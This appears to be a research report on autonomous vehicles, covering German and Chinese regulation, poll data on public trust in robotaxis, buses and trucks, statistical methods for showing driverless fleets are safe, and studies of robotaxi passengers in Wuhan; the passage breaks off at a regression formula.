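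Under a 2021 law, Germany uses one procedure for every type of autonomous vehicle. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and the responsible state authority then approves the area where it will run. A qualified person, the technical supervisor, must be able to remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre. A company that carries passengers also needs a licence under ordinary passenger transport law.

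China comes closest to setting rules by vehicle purpose. Under its Ministry of Transport's December 2023 guidelines, autonomous buses and freight trucks should in principle have a driver or safety officer on board. Fully automated taxis may run without one in areas the city government has approved, as long as each remote safety officer looks after no more than three cars. The guidelines bar all autonomous vehicles from carrying dangerous goods. Robotaxis have the lightest staffing rule even though they drive on the most complex streets, which fits the view that regulators worry more about how bad a crash could be than about how hard the driving is.

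### Safeguards, relics and protected interests

Many of these barriers combine a real safeguard with an outdated way of providing it. Regulators can drop the outdated method while keeping the safeguard.

| Rule | What it protects | If nobody is driving |
|---|---|---|
| Foot control for car brakes | A human driver's ability to stop | A relic |
| Stopping distance for cars | Everyone on the road | Still needed |
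| Limits on truck drivers' hours | Other road users, from tired drivers | A relic on the truck, worth considering for remote staff |
| Checks on cargo during a trip | Other road users, from falling loads | Still needed, but someone else must do them |
| Warning triangles | Approaching drivers | The warning is needed, the walk along the road is not |
| Help with wheelchair straps | Disabled passengers | Still needed |
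| Protection for transit workers | Jobs | Still applies |
| City limits on sidewalk robots | Room on the footpath | Still applies |

Arguments about jobs and about safety often come from the same groups. FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* reported that a federation of transport unions, which had also criticised the evidence, objected over jobs when Aurora and Waymo first applied to use beacons. OOIDA has an interest too, since its members drive for a living, but it could still be right about bends. FMCSA made much the same point in 2024.

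The two kinds of argument differ in what evidence would settle them. To settle the one about bends, researchers could park a truck beyond a sharp curve with triangles, then with beacons, then with neither, and record when approaching drivers first react. If the beacons did as well as the triangles, OOIDA would lose its best objection. No such experiment would satisfy someone who opposes driverless trucks because they put drivers out of work. That concern is legitimate, and a legislature can act on it by requiring staff or paying for retraining, but a company can't answer it by making the truck safer.

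## Do people trust the different vehicles differently?

When pollsters ask the same people about several types of driverless vehicle, heavy trucks usually get the least favourable answers. The order of the others changes with the country, the year and the question. Most polls measure trust indirectly, by asking whether people favour a vehicle, worry about it, would use it or feel comfortable near it. The answers only roughly indicate whether people are willing to rely on a vehicle or be exposed to it.

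### What the polls found

The broadest American comparison is in Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars*, which asked whether people favoured or opposed using driverless-car technology in other vehicles. The survey covered 10,260 adults in November 2021, according to eMarketer's *Attitudes Toward the Widespread Use of Driverless Cars According to US Adults* (2022). For 18-wheeler trucks, 20% were in favour and 59% opposed. For public buses, 34% were in favour and 43% opposed. Support was highest for taxis and delivery vehicles, with about four in ten in favour of each and about a third opposed.

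People could oppose driverless trucks for reasons other than safety, but concern about drivers' jobs probably doesn't explain the extra opposition to trucks. In the same survey, 83% expected driverless passenger vehicles to put many people who drive others or deliver things for a living out of work. Yet people least opposed driverless taxis and delivery vehicles, which threaten those jobs.

Deloitte's *2025 Global Automotive Consumer Study* (2025) measured concern instead of approval. Between October and December 2024, about 12,000 people in eight markets, including 937 in the United States, said how concerned they were about robotaxis operating where they live and about commercial vehicles driving themselves on the highway.

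| Market | Concerned about robotaxis | Concerned about commercial vehicles | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 64% | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 67% | 15 |
| Germany | 36% | 51% | 15 |
| China | 43% | 47% | 4 |
| Japan | 41% | 52% | 11 |
| South Korea | 44% | 65% | 21 |
| Southeast Asia | 48% | 64% | 16 |
| India | 63% | 74% | 11 |

Commercial vehicles worried more people in every market. However, Deloitte's survey varied the location as well as the type of vehicle, so some of the gap may come from fear of any vehicle that drives itself at highway speed.

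People can also be fairly comfortable with driverless trucks, depending on what they imagine the trucks doing. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,898 American vehicle owners in April 2026. On its 100-point scale, comfort with goods travelling in driverless commercial vehicles scored 46, the highest of seven measures. Yet only 16% of respondents were comfortable sharing the road with driverless semi-trucks, and 43% thought them less safe than trucks with human drivers. A score and a percentage aren't directly comparable, but people seem more comfortable with driverless trucks carrying their goods than with driving beside them.

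Germans were more open to using driverless buses than driverless taxis, whereas Pew found the opposite among Americans. *Die Hälfte der Deutschen sagt dem autonomen Fahren eine große Zukunft voraus* (2025), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports a telephone poll of 1,004 people aged 16 and over in the summer of 2025. Respondents could imagine using a driverless metro (72%), bus (70%), shuttle (68%), private car (57%), taxi (56%), regional or long-distance train (44%), ship (34%) and plane (27%). These figures combine "yes, definitely" and "probably yes" answers, according to the accompanying slides (Bitkom, 2025). The poll didn't cover trucks.

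The German preference for buses may not be stable. Two years earlier, in Bitkom's *Autonome Mobilität* (2023), taxis were at 74% and buses at 73%. The bus figure rose to 76% in Bitkom's *Autonome Verkehrsmittel* (2024). Over the full two years, taxis lost 18 points and buses lost three. Chance usually moves a figure by no more than about three points in a poll of about 1,000 people, so it cannot explain the drop for taxis.

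Bad rides can't be the reason either. According to Bitkom (2026), Moia became the first company to test a driverless ride service with passengers in Hamburg only in July 2026. Germans either changed their minds about a vehicle that hardly any of them had used, or responded to some change in the list of options.

### A small experiment with a robotic tail

*TailCue* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested whether a furry robotic tail on a car or a delivery robot could convey emotions to people nearby through its movements. It also compared people's trust in the two machines. The 21 participants watched 28 online videos, covering four scenes with seven signals each (six tail movements and one text message). After each video, they rated the statements "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system" from 1 to 5.

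Average trust was 3.28 when a delivery robot needed somebody to press a lift button and 3.32 when a robot was stuck and needed somebody to clear its way, compared with 2.89 when a car was trying to move into the participant's lane. The difference between each robot scene and the car scene was statistically significant. The researchers reported no significant difference in trust between either robot scene and a fourth scene, in which a car was about to reverse towards the participant.

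This is very weak evidence that people trust delivery robots more than cars. The gaps are about 0.4 points, and all three averages are close to the midpoint of 3. The 588 sets of ratings came from only 21 people, mostly students, with an average age of 26. They rated videos and were in no danger. The tail may also have affected the ratings, since participants identified the intended emotion in only 28% of trials and some found the tail distracting.

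The bigger problem is that the task changed along with the vehicle. People showed trust in the robot by pressing a button for it, and in the car by letting it cut in ahead of them. Separating the effect of the vehicle from the effect of the task would have required a robot that cut across someone's path and a car that asked for help.

### Four possible reasons

These vehicles differ in whether people choose to be exposed to them, whether they are inside or outside the vehicle, how severe a failure would be, and whether they can leave or complain.

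| Situation | Chosen? | Position | What a bad failure could do | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riding in a robotaxi | Yes | Inside | Injure the people in one car, or someone it hits | End the trip, complain, use another service |
| Riding in a driverless bus | Partly, if nothing else runs | Inside | Injure many passengers | Get off at a stop, complain to the agency |
| Walking near a delivery vehicle | No | Outside | Injure one person or a few | Keep away, but there is no service to cancel |
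| Driving beside a driverless truck | No | Outside | Kill several people at motorway speed | Drop back or take an exit |

Whether people choose to encounter a vehicle does not explain differences in trust well. Pew's respondents favoured driverless taxis and delivery vehicles about equally, even though people choose to hail a taxi but meet other people's delivery vehicles without choosing to.

Being inside or outside the vehicle also seems to matter little. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026. Of these, 24.7% would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, 24.5% driving alongside one and 22.0% walking or cycling near one. All three situations involve the same kind of vehicle, so comparing them is a cleaner test than comparing a car with a truck. Two effects could still cancel out, if people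 like choosing the ride but dislike being shut inside.

In an older poll by Northeastern University and Gallup, 59% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable riding in self-driving cars every day, and 62% said they would be uncomfortable sharing the road with self-driving trucks (Route Fifty, *Most Americans Uncomfortable With Self-Driving Cars, Survey Finds*, 2018). That gap is much smaller than Pew's, and many people who dislike the idea of a truck beside them apparently dislike the idea of riding in the car nearly as much.

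Severity explains the differences in trust best. It correctly predicts that people will trust trucks least, and it also explains why trust varies with the purpose of a trip, even for the same kind of vehicle. In JD Power's survey, 54% of people had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% to transport children. The user chooses both trips, and the main difference is the harm a crash could do. The 23-point gap is about as large as the gap in opposition between trucks and taxis in Pew's survey.

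In Germany, the severity of a possible crash could explain the low figures for ships and planes, but not why buses scored higher than taxis, since a bus crash can hurt far more people. Perhaps Germans were thinking of how safe buses and metros already are. Assembly's *Consumers Are Souring on Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of J.D. Power's 2023 survey, reports that Americans were least comfortable with riding in a fully automated vehicle and using driverless public transit. Whatever reassures Germans about public transport doesn't seem to reassure American vehicle owners, many of whom may rarely take a bus.

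The polls barely cover people's ability to leave or complain. The closest evidence is that only 16.1% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents would feel comfortable sharing a driverless ride with strangers, nearly nine points fewer than would feel comfortable riding alone. A passenger can't easily get away from a stranger in a moving car. But TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* attributes the gap to social discomfort, and people might dislike sharing a taxi with strangers just as much if a human were driving. The survey would need a question about shared rides with a human driver to show whether the driver's absence contributes to the gap.

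Three in four people in the same survey wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and just as many wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. People who had ridden in a driverless car wanted both as much as those who had not. So the wish to be able to take control appears to be real and lasting, but nobody has shown that it makes people prefer one kind of vehicle to another.

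### Could it all be one attitude?

A rival explanation is that people have a general attitude to automation and the type of vehicle matters little. On this view, that attitude depends on their age, education, country, the news and their own experience. Someone who dislikes one type of self-driving vehicle would then dislike the others too.

*Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2025) surveyed 2,000 people in South Korea in July 2019. Respondents' views of AI-based robots in general, including their perceived risk and image, predicted whether they accepted autonomous vehicles. This supports the idea that acceptance reflects a general attitude, but the study didn't compare vehicle types, so it can't show that type is unimportant. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) takes a middle position, in which trust depends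 on both personal traits and the driving situation.

Several American results support the same conclusion as the Korean ones. Batur and Pendyala found that people with a graduate degree were roughly three times as likely as those with a high school education or less to feel comfortable in all four situations. A UC San Diego analysis of 4,631 members of Pew's survey panel found strong interest among educated people who follow technology, and reluctance among people with lower incomes or living outside metropolitan areas. JD Power's overall index was 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. If people judged each service by its record, the index might have changed more while robotaxis were spreading to new cities.

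Country is one source of general attitudes, and it matters more than vehicle type in the Deloitte figures, though vehicle type adds a good deal. Differences between countries account for about 57% of the variation among the sixteen percentages in the table above, and differences between robotaxis and commercial vehicles account for about 38%. The remaining 5% arises because the gap between vehicle types is wider in some countries than in others. These averages don't show how much individuals differ within a country, and people in some countries may be readier to tell a pollster that they are concerned.

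Opposition to driverless vehicles varies more by vehicle type than by gender. Fast Company Middle East gives a breakdown that appears to come from Pew's 2021 survey. Two thirds of women opposed driverless trucks, 51% opposed buses and 39% opposed taxis and delivery vehicles, compared with 53%, 35% and 29% of men. Women were 10 to 16 points more opposed to each type, but the gap between trucks and taxis was larger, at 27 points among women and 24 among men. Both groups opposed trucks most and taxis and delivery vehicles least.

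People may not have a single general attitude toward autonomous vehicles, because they can expect benefits from the technology and still worry about it. In Deloitte's survey, India had the highest share of people who thought AI in vehicles would be beneficial (82%), and Germany had the lowest (41%). Yet Indians were the most concerned about both kinds of driverless vehicle, and Germans were the least concerned about robotaxis.

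A person's general attitude to autonomous vehicles seems to determine how much they trust them overall, and the prospect of a severe crash seems to lower trust in trucks further. The evidence for anything more detailed, such as a reliable ranking of taxis, buses and delivery vans, is poor. Checking how well each person's answer about one vehicle predicts their answer about another would be a better test, but pollsters mostly publish only group totals.

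### Imagined vehicles and real ones

Most of these answers are guesses about a vehicle the person has never used. Batur and Pendyala found that about 7% of American adults had ridden in a self-driving car. Pew found 5% in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

The few people who had ridden in a driverless car were far more positive. In Pew's survey, 40% of them would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, who also counted people who felt "somewhat comfortable", found that 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders would be comfortable riding alone. Because riders were so rare, about four fifths of the people who said they would be comfortable had never been in a driverless car.

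Riding may well build trust, but these surveys can't show how much, because the first riders were not typical. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden (10.2% against 4.1%), and adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those aged 65 and over. Men and younger adults were already keener in Pew's 2021 survey, when very few people could have ridden. To measure the effect of riding, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a first ride, and include some who got in reluctantly.

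Robotaxi riders also seem more positive about kinds of automated vehicle they haven't necessarily tried. In J.D. Power's 2023 survey, riders scored 67 on the confidence index and other people scored 37, according to Kämpfer, Bublitz and Herdrich (2024) in *Safer, Cleaner, More Equitable*. They wrote the paper for PAVE Europe, a coalition that promotes public education about automated vehicles and whose contributors included Waymo. The index combines personal vehicles, commercial vehicles and public transit (J.D. Power, 2023), so a gap that large probably extends to buses and trucks.

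If riding in robotaxis makes people trust autonomous trucks, that is evidence that they have a general attitude toward autonomous vehicles, although their trust in the trucks would be poorly calibrated.

Knowledge doesn't reliably increase trust. In Pew's 2021 survey, 54% of people who had heard a lot about driverless cars wanted to ride in one, compared with about a fifth of those who had heard nothing. But Kämpfer and colleagues describe a Chinese study in which people with a more accurate understanding of the technology were more sceptical. Pew asked how much people had heard, which is different from how well they understand the technology, and people who are already interested in driverless cars will hear more about them.

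None of these polls covered sidewalk robots or compared people who had used two kinds of driverless vehicle, such as a robotaxi and a shuttle. None included the freight companies that decide whether to put goods on a driverless truck. Even JD Power's 16% for sharing the road with trucks mostly reflects what people imagine. Its sample of vehicle owners was national, while Aurora's driverless trucks kept to a few routes in the south-west, so hardly any respondents can have driven beside one.

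## How much driving does it take to show that each kind is safe?

The simplest evidence of a driverless truck's safety is the number of crashes over a known distance. A modest fleet can drive enough within months to show a lot about its minor crashes, but it might need decades to show as much about deaths, because they are so rare even with human drivers.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has a certain kind of crash at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and one crash doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it drives n miles without such a crash is

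P(no crash) = e^(−λn)

The higher the true rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three in statistics says that if a fleet drives n miles without a crash, you can be 95% confident that its true crash rate is below 3/n per mile. To show at that confidence level that its rate is below a benchmark of r crashes per mile, a fleet therefore needs to drive 3/r miles without a crash.

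American roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023 and 1.20 in 2024, according to Truck Driver News. At an illustrative rate of 1.25, a fleet needs to drive 240 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. Thirty trucks that each drive 200,000 miles a year, close to the pace of Aurora's busiest truck, would take 40 years to drive that far. Injury crashes are far more common, so a comparison based on them takes fewer miles. If human drivers have three per million miles, one million miles without an injury crash are enough, and the thirty trucks would drive that in two months.

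Forty years is the best case because it assumes no deaths. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance to 380 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving the original distance without a death, and a fleet with half the human death rate has a 22% chance. A death therefore wouldn't show that the fleet was dangerous.

At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites calculations at that level, in which a typical vehicle would need 725,000 crash-free miles to show that it crashes less often than human drivers. A heavy truck would need 2.6 million, because it is compared with professional drivers on fairly safe freeways. For fatal crashes, the typical vehicle would need more miles than the truck, 300 million compared with 241 million.

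### Which human drivers to compare with

The human crash rate that a driverless fleet has to beat varies a lot with the vehicle and the road. The table gives these rates and how many miles a fleet must drive without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is lower.

| Human-driven vehicle | Roads | Event | Rate per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | San Francisco streets | Injury | 6.71 | 450,000 |
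| Car | Phoenix streets | Injury | 1.95 | 1.5 million |
| Car | Streets in five urban areas | Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Bus | All | Injury | 0.54 | 5.5 million |
| Bus | All | Death | 0.0115 | 260 million |
| Large truck | Interstates | Any crash | 1.10 | 2.7 million |
| Large truck | All | Injury | 0.36 | 8.3 million |
| Large truck | All | Death | 0.0176 | 170 million |

The car rates come from Waymo, which derived them from police records and left out freeways. The rates for buses and trucks on all roads are for 2022. Their mileage comes from FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025), and their counts come from that guide and FMCSA's *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022*.

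The interstate crash rate is the best match for the driving a driverless truck does. For FMCSA's *Naturalistic Driving Data Baseline for Automated Driving System-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2021), the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute used cameras and motion sensors that trucks carried over 3.44 billion miles. The equipment recorded the crashes, so the researchers didn't have to estimate how many went unreported. The rate ranged from 0.80 crashes per million miles on Interstate 40 to 1.36 on Interstate 95. Interstates 10 and 35 both cross Texas, but their rates were 0.85 and 1.32, so a fleet with the same crash rate on both could do better than human truckers on Interstate 35 and worse on Interstate 10.

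These figures have no such match for fatal truck crashes, about 27% of which happened on interstates. Assuming interstates carried half of all truck miles, the rate there would be about 0.95 trucks in fatal crashes per 100 million miles instead of 1.76. A truck that stays on interstates would then need about 316 million miles without a fatal crash, nearly double the number in the table.

The mileage data for buses are worse, because FMCSA gives one total for everything with at least nine seats, from school buses to intercity coaches. Of the 213 buses in fatal crashes in 2022, 87 were school buses and 74 were transit buses. Without separate mileage, these figures can't show how safely people drive city buses, which a transit agency would want to know before replacing a human driver.

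Comparisons can also mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo points out that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so a fleet of average drivers would look over 70% worse than average if someone compared its rate with the 1.9 figure.

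The 240-million-mile example has the same flaw. It divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, although many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. FMCSA counted 60,048 drivers in fatal crashes in 2022, or about 1.88 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the distance required without a fatal crash falls to 160 million miles. By this measure, trucks have a slightly lower rate than the average vehicle, at 1.76. An empty cab also reduces deaths even if the driving is no safer, since 1,097 of the 5,936 people killed in large-truck crashes that year were in a truck.

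Careful benchmarks can disagree. *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo with human drivers and put the human rate at 4.06 crashes of all severities per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes alone is 3.77. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, and adds nearly half again to account for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they raise the estimated human crash rate and so make Waymo's cars look better.

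Sidewalk robots have no good benchmark. The person who would otherwise bring the parcel might walk, cycle or drive, and each choice exposes other people to a different risk. Police crash records contain little information about how often couriers on foot knock people over, and they probably wouldn't include a blind pedestrian who trips over a parked robot. Miles are also a poor measure of exposure, because a robot at 6 km/h spends as long beside pedestrians in one mile as a car at 50 km/h does in eight. Injuries per hour on the footpath would be a better measure, but cities would first have to make companies report both injuries and hours.

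### If the system improves as it drives

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but companies change their software after failures. Perrone uses a reliability-growth model, of a kind that engineers first developed for military equipment, in which the failure rate falls as miles accumulate:

λ(t) = α × t^(−β) × s

Here t is the miles driven so far, α sets the starting failure rate, s is the number of deaths in a fatal failure, and β measures how fast the system improves. Each doubling of the miles cuts the rate by 19% if β is 0.3, and by 29% if it is 0.5. Setting the rate equal to a target and solving for the miles gives

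R = (α × s / λ_target)^(1/β)

In Perrone's example, α is 0.01, s is 2 and the target is one death per 100 million miles, so the bracket comes to two million. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. With β at 0.5, the system needs 4 × 10^12 miles, which would take all American drivers 15 months. With β at 0.3, it needs about 10^21 miles, which would take them over 300 million years.

The starting rate matters too. If α is 0.0001, a value Perrone also mentions, and β is 0.5, the requirement falls to 400 million miles. Perrone chose his inputs for illustration and didn't fit them to any fleet, and they don't match Waymo's record. With α at 0.01 and the faster improvement, the formula gives more than one death per million miles after the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June 2026. That is about a hundred times the rate of serious-injury and fatal crashes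 that Waymo reports.

The model is more useful over short distances. A company can plot how often its trucks brake for no reason, estimate β from the slope, and see whether its fixes are working. Extending that line across several powers of ten is guesswork, partly because the curve assumes that updates never introduce new faults. Updates also complicate the rule of three. If each update creates a new system, the count of clean miles restarts at zero; otherwise it includes miles driven by older and possibly worse software.

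### Evidence that needs fewer miles

Tests of particular situations can replace a lot of driving, because the rule of three also works for trials. If a truck handles 300 staged cut-ins without a failure, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 1%. If trucks meet such a cut-in once every 10,000 miles, that means there would probably be fewer than one such failure per million miles, which would take three million clean miles to show on the road. ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard, gives a framework for scenario testing, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) cites it in setting out a method for judging how autonomous vehicles behave in traffic. However, testers have to think of the situation first and know how often it occurs.

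Simulated runs are cheap and can safely include children running into the road. Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials*, warn that small differences in sensor noise, weather and traffic behaviour can make a system do worse on real roads than in the virtual ones. A company can check for this by staging some of the same scenes on a track. A truck simulator also has to model the trailer and its load accurately, which a simulator built for cars doesn't need to do.

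Counting less severe events can also reduce the driving needed. The Virginia Tech researchers counted near-crashes as well as crashes, because near-crashes are more frequent and have many of the same causes. They also measured following distance, hard braking and lane-keeping over 3.2 million miles, so that developers could compare a driverless truck with ordinary truckers. But the link between minor and severe events comes from human driving and may not hold for software. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one that causes a serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars have about 60. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes therefore understates its reduction in serious ones. But minor events would overstate the improvement from a system that drives smoothly and has rare, severe failures.

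Some fleets don't publish their mileage, so their crash rates can't be calculated. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles with the mix among human drivers. If crashes at junctions make up a smaller share for driverless vehicles, the system is probably relatively good at junctions. However, this method would not detect a fleet that crashed ten times as often as humans in the same proportions.

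Engineers can combine this evidence with road miles using Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a degree of confidence and updates it. Suppose tests justify 90% confidence that a truck has half the benchmark death rate of 1.25, and the only alternative is that it has three times the benchmark rate. About 24 million miles without a death would then raise the confidence to 95%, so the thirty trucks would need four years instead of 40. Starting from 50% confidence, it would take 94 million miles. Most of the reduction in miles comes from the tests, so the result depends on whether they justify 90% confidence. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, which simplifies the reasoning in ways that avoid overestimating safety.

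### Safety cases

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. UL 4600, a standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product should address. The company makes its own claims and has to support each with an argument and evidence. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test distance.

For a truck, the main claim might be that it can haul freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody aboard. The company would break this into smaller claims, for example that the truck will stop for a stalled car at night, or that it can get off the road after a tyre bursts. Track tests might support the first, and a simulation checked against real blowouts might support the second. A reviewer can then look for the claim with the weakest support, which they couldn't identify from a crash rate.

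Waymo makes its case for safety at three levels: the design of the system, its behaviour on the road, and the running of the service. It decides whether new software is safe enough before releasing it, then uses crash records to check that its process works.

The drawback of a safety case is that the company writes it and knows which conclusion it wants. Aurora's trucks had covered about 1,200 driverless miles at launch. By the rule of three, even if they had no crashes, that distance could rule out only a rate above one crash per 400 miles. Nearly all the support for Aurora's safety case had to come from other evidence, which Paccar and the public could not simply look up in a table of crashes.

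### Does evidence from cars count for trucks?

A company that has driven millions of miles in cars will want to count them as evidence of safety when it puts the same driving system in a van or a truck. This is partly reasonable.

| | Car to delivery van | Car to heavy truck |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising signals, signs and people | Mostly carries over | Mostly carries over, once engineers recheck the sensors in their new positions |
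| Predicting other road users | Carries over | Partly; drivers cut in ahead of trucks and linger beside trailers |
| Braking | Changes with the load | Takes longer, varies with the load, and the trailer can swing |
| Blind spots | Larger body, new gaps | A long trailer hides the rear and cuts corners |
| Occupants | Nobody to protect, but cargo can shift | The same, with far heavier cargo |
| Roads | Much the same streets | Motorways, at speeds where mistakes do more harm |
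| The company's testing and incident procedures | Carry over | Carry over, with new staff and depots |

Robotaxi driving therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the safety of a van on city streets. It also gives a truck some ability to recognise what is around it, but very little evidence that the truck can respond in time.

Safety evidence from one city may not apply in another, even for the same vehicle. Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS found Waymo's crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

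When insurers estimate the risk of a new group, they give its own record a weight of n / (n + k), where n is its miles and k is a constant, and fill in the rest from related groups. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to Waymo's cars in four cities. If k were five million miles, a truck fleet with 440,000 miles would get a weight of 8%, and cars would supply the other 92% of the estimate. That might be sensible for a robotaxi in a new city, but it would be reckless for a truck. The more the groups differ, the smaller k should be, so the estimate for trucks has to depend more on their own short record.

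### The case for one standard

People outside these vehicles don't choose which kind they encounter, so it seems fair to promise them the same protection whatever the vehicle is carrying. A single standard would also be cheaper for regulators to run, and it would stop companies from choosing whichever class had the easiest rules. With separate standards, regulators would have to make a ruling each time a vehicle was put to a different use, as Nuro's was. UL 4600 already covers autonomous products in general, and Germany approves every type of autonomous vehicle through one procedure.

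A standard shared by every kind of vehicle causes trouble when it is a fixed number. If regulators allowed all driverless vehicles the average American rate of 1.88 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, driverless buses could have a rate over 60% higher than human-driven ones and still pass. On the assumption above about truck miles, trucks that kept to interstates could have about twice the rate of the drivers they replaced. If regulators chose the lowest rate instead, they might keep robotaxis off city streets where they would have saved lives. For sidewalk robots, a limit per mile would mean little at any level.

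A better common rule would require each vehicle to be at least as safe as the human-driven one it replaces, on the same roads. Every company would have to show this with the same level of confidence and publish its crashes and miles, but the benchmark would differ by vehicle. Supporters of a single limit could object that this accepts whatever danger trucks already pose. This is a fair objection, but a per-mile limit would treat a truck's mile the same as a van's, even though it takes many vans to move the same freight.

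## What do robotaxi passengers and cities need before they rely on the service?

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles for a good comparison with human drivers on injuries, but not on deaths. Besides a low crash rate, passengers need the car to arrive, stop somewhere safe and let them out, and they need someone to respond when it doesn't. Cities also have to deal with the cars' effects on buses and fire engines, which crash statistics mostly don't capture.

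### From booking to drop-off

Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, studied each stage of a robotaxi trip. They interviewed 18 people in China who had recently used robotaxis, and took 22 rides themselves, keeping a diary of each. The interviewees mostly used Baidu's Apollo Go. All the interviewees were 19 to 29 years old, so the study provides little evidence about older passengers, such as an 80-year-old with a walking frame.

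| Stage | Whom the passenger depends on | What went wrong for riders | What the passenger needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | The operator | No estimate until a car accepted; five minutes became ten | Where the nearest car is and an honest arrival time |
| Pick-up | The operator's map, then the car | A walk of 10 to 20 minutes to a fixed point; a car that stopped 50 m too far on | A safe stopping place nearby |
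| Ride | The car, then a remote worker | Two robotaxis blocked each other for 10 minutes or more | Why the car has stopped, and how to reach a person |
| Drop-off | The car | A passenger got out beside 200 m of guardrail | A way to ask the car to go a little further |

A human driver solves most of these problems without anyone noticing. The passenger beside the guardrail had picked the spot in the app, which didn't show the guardrail, and had to walk along the road close to passing cars. If a car had hit the passenger, a company that counted crashes as Waymo does would have left the crash out, because Waymo counts only crashes that involve contact with its own car.

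During the ride, the passenger relies on the car until something seems wrong. On one of the researchers' trips, the car began driving abnormally slowly. Deng wanted to get out, couldn't find an emergency button, and eventually noticed a phone icon on the screen. Customer service answered, and a remote safety driver took over and stopped the car, but nobody gave a useful explanation afterwards. The researchers also noticed that a safety video showed an emergency door-release button, while the sign on the door said to pull the handle twice.

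Conflicting instructions are easy to fix, and one interviewee suggested teaching people about the controls while they wait for the car. An emergency call needs a phone connection, but the button that makes the car pull over should work without one, since a lost connection is one reason a passenger might press it.

Riders told Deng and He that their trust grew with uneventful trips. One, who had taken more than 100 rides in Wuhan, had gradually stopped worrying that the car might lose its signal. About five months later, dozens of Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan's roads, probably because they had lost their connection. A hundred smooth rides are decent evidence about ordinary driving but provide almost no evidence about failures that affect the whole fleet at once.

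Another rider trusted the companies less because they suspend service in extreme weather, which he saw as giving up. That seems backwards, because stopping when conditions go beyond the cars' operational design domain (ODD) is what a careful operator should do. It would help if the app explained why service was suspended. Riders also wanted explanations inside the car, above all after hard braking or a long stop. One said that Apollo Go's cars always used the same sentence about traffic being a bit complex.

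Deng and He turned these complaints into a design framework for the four stages, with more disclosure at booking, better stopping places, explanations during the ride and a feedback system that shows riders what the company did with their comments. They present it as an initial set of priorities. Nobody has yet tested whether these features raise trust, or whether they would also raise trust in a service that didn't deserve it.

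### What travellers in Wuhan said

In *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2026) surveyed travellers in Wuhan while Apollo Go was charging roughly a third of the usual taxi fare. They handed out questionnaires around more than 40 pick-up points in October 2024 and ran an online version in March 2025. They kept 336 responses after dropping people who had answered too quickly. Cai and Wang describe the respondents as actual users, but only 60.1% had ridden in one of the cars. More than 80% were in their twenties or thirties.

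About 66% agreed that the technology was reliable and stable, 28% were neutral and 6% disagreed. Yet 77% thought that laws and oversight were too weak, so at least 43% held both views. The two views are consistent if these people trusted the cars but still wanted someone to check on the company.

Each person also ranked a robotaxi, a taxi, public transport and a private car for ten real trips across the city. To find out which attitudes predicted how often someone put the robotaxi first, Cai and Wang used a structural equation model. The first part of such a model infers attitudes that nobody can observe directly from groups of related answers. For example, people who call robotaxis safe also tend to think the technology is reliable, so the model treats both answers as signs of trust. The second part works much like an ordinary regression:

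robotaxi choices = β₁ × trust + β₂ × cost sensitivity + … + error

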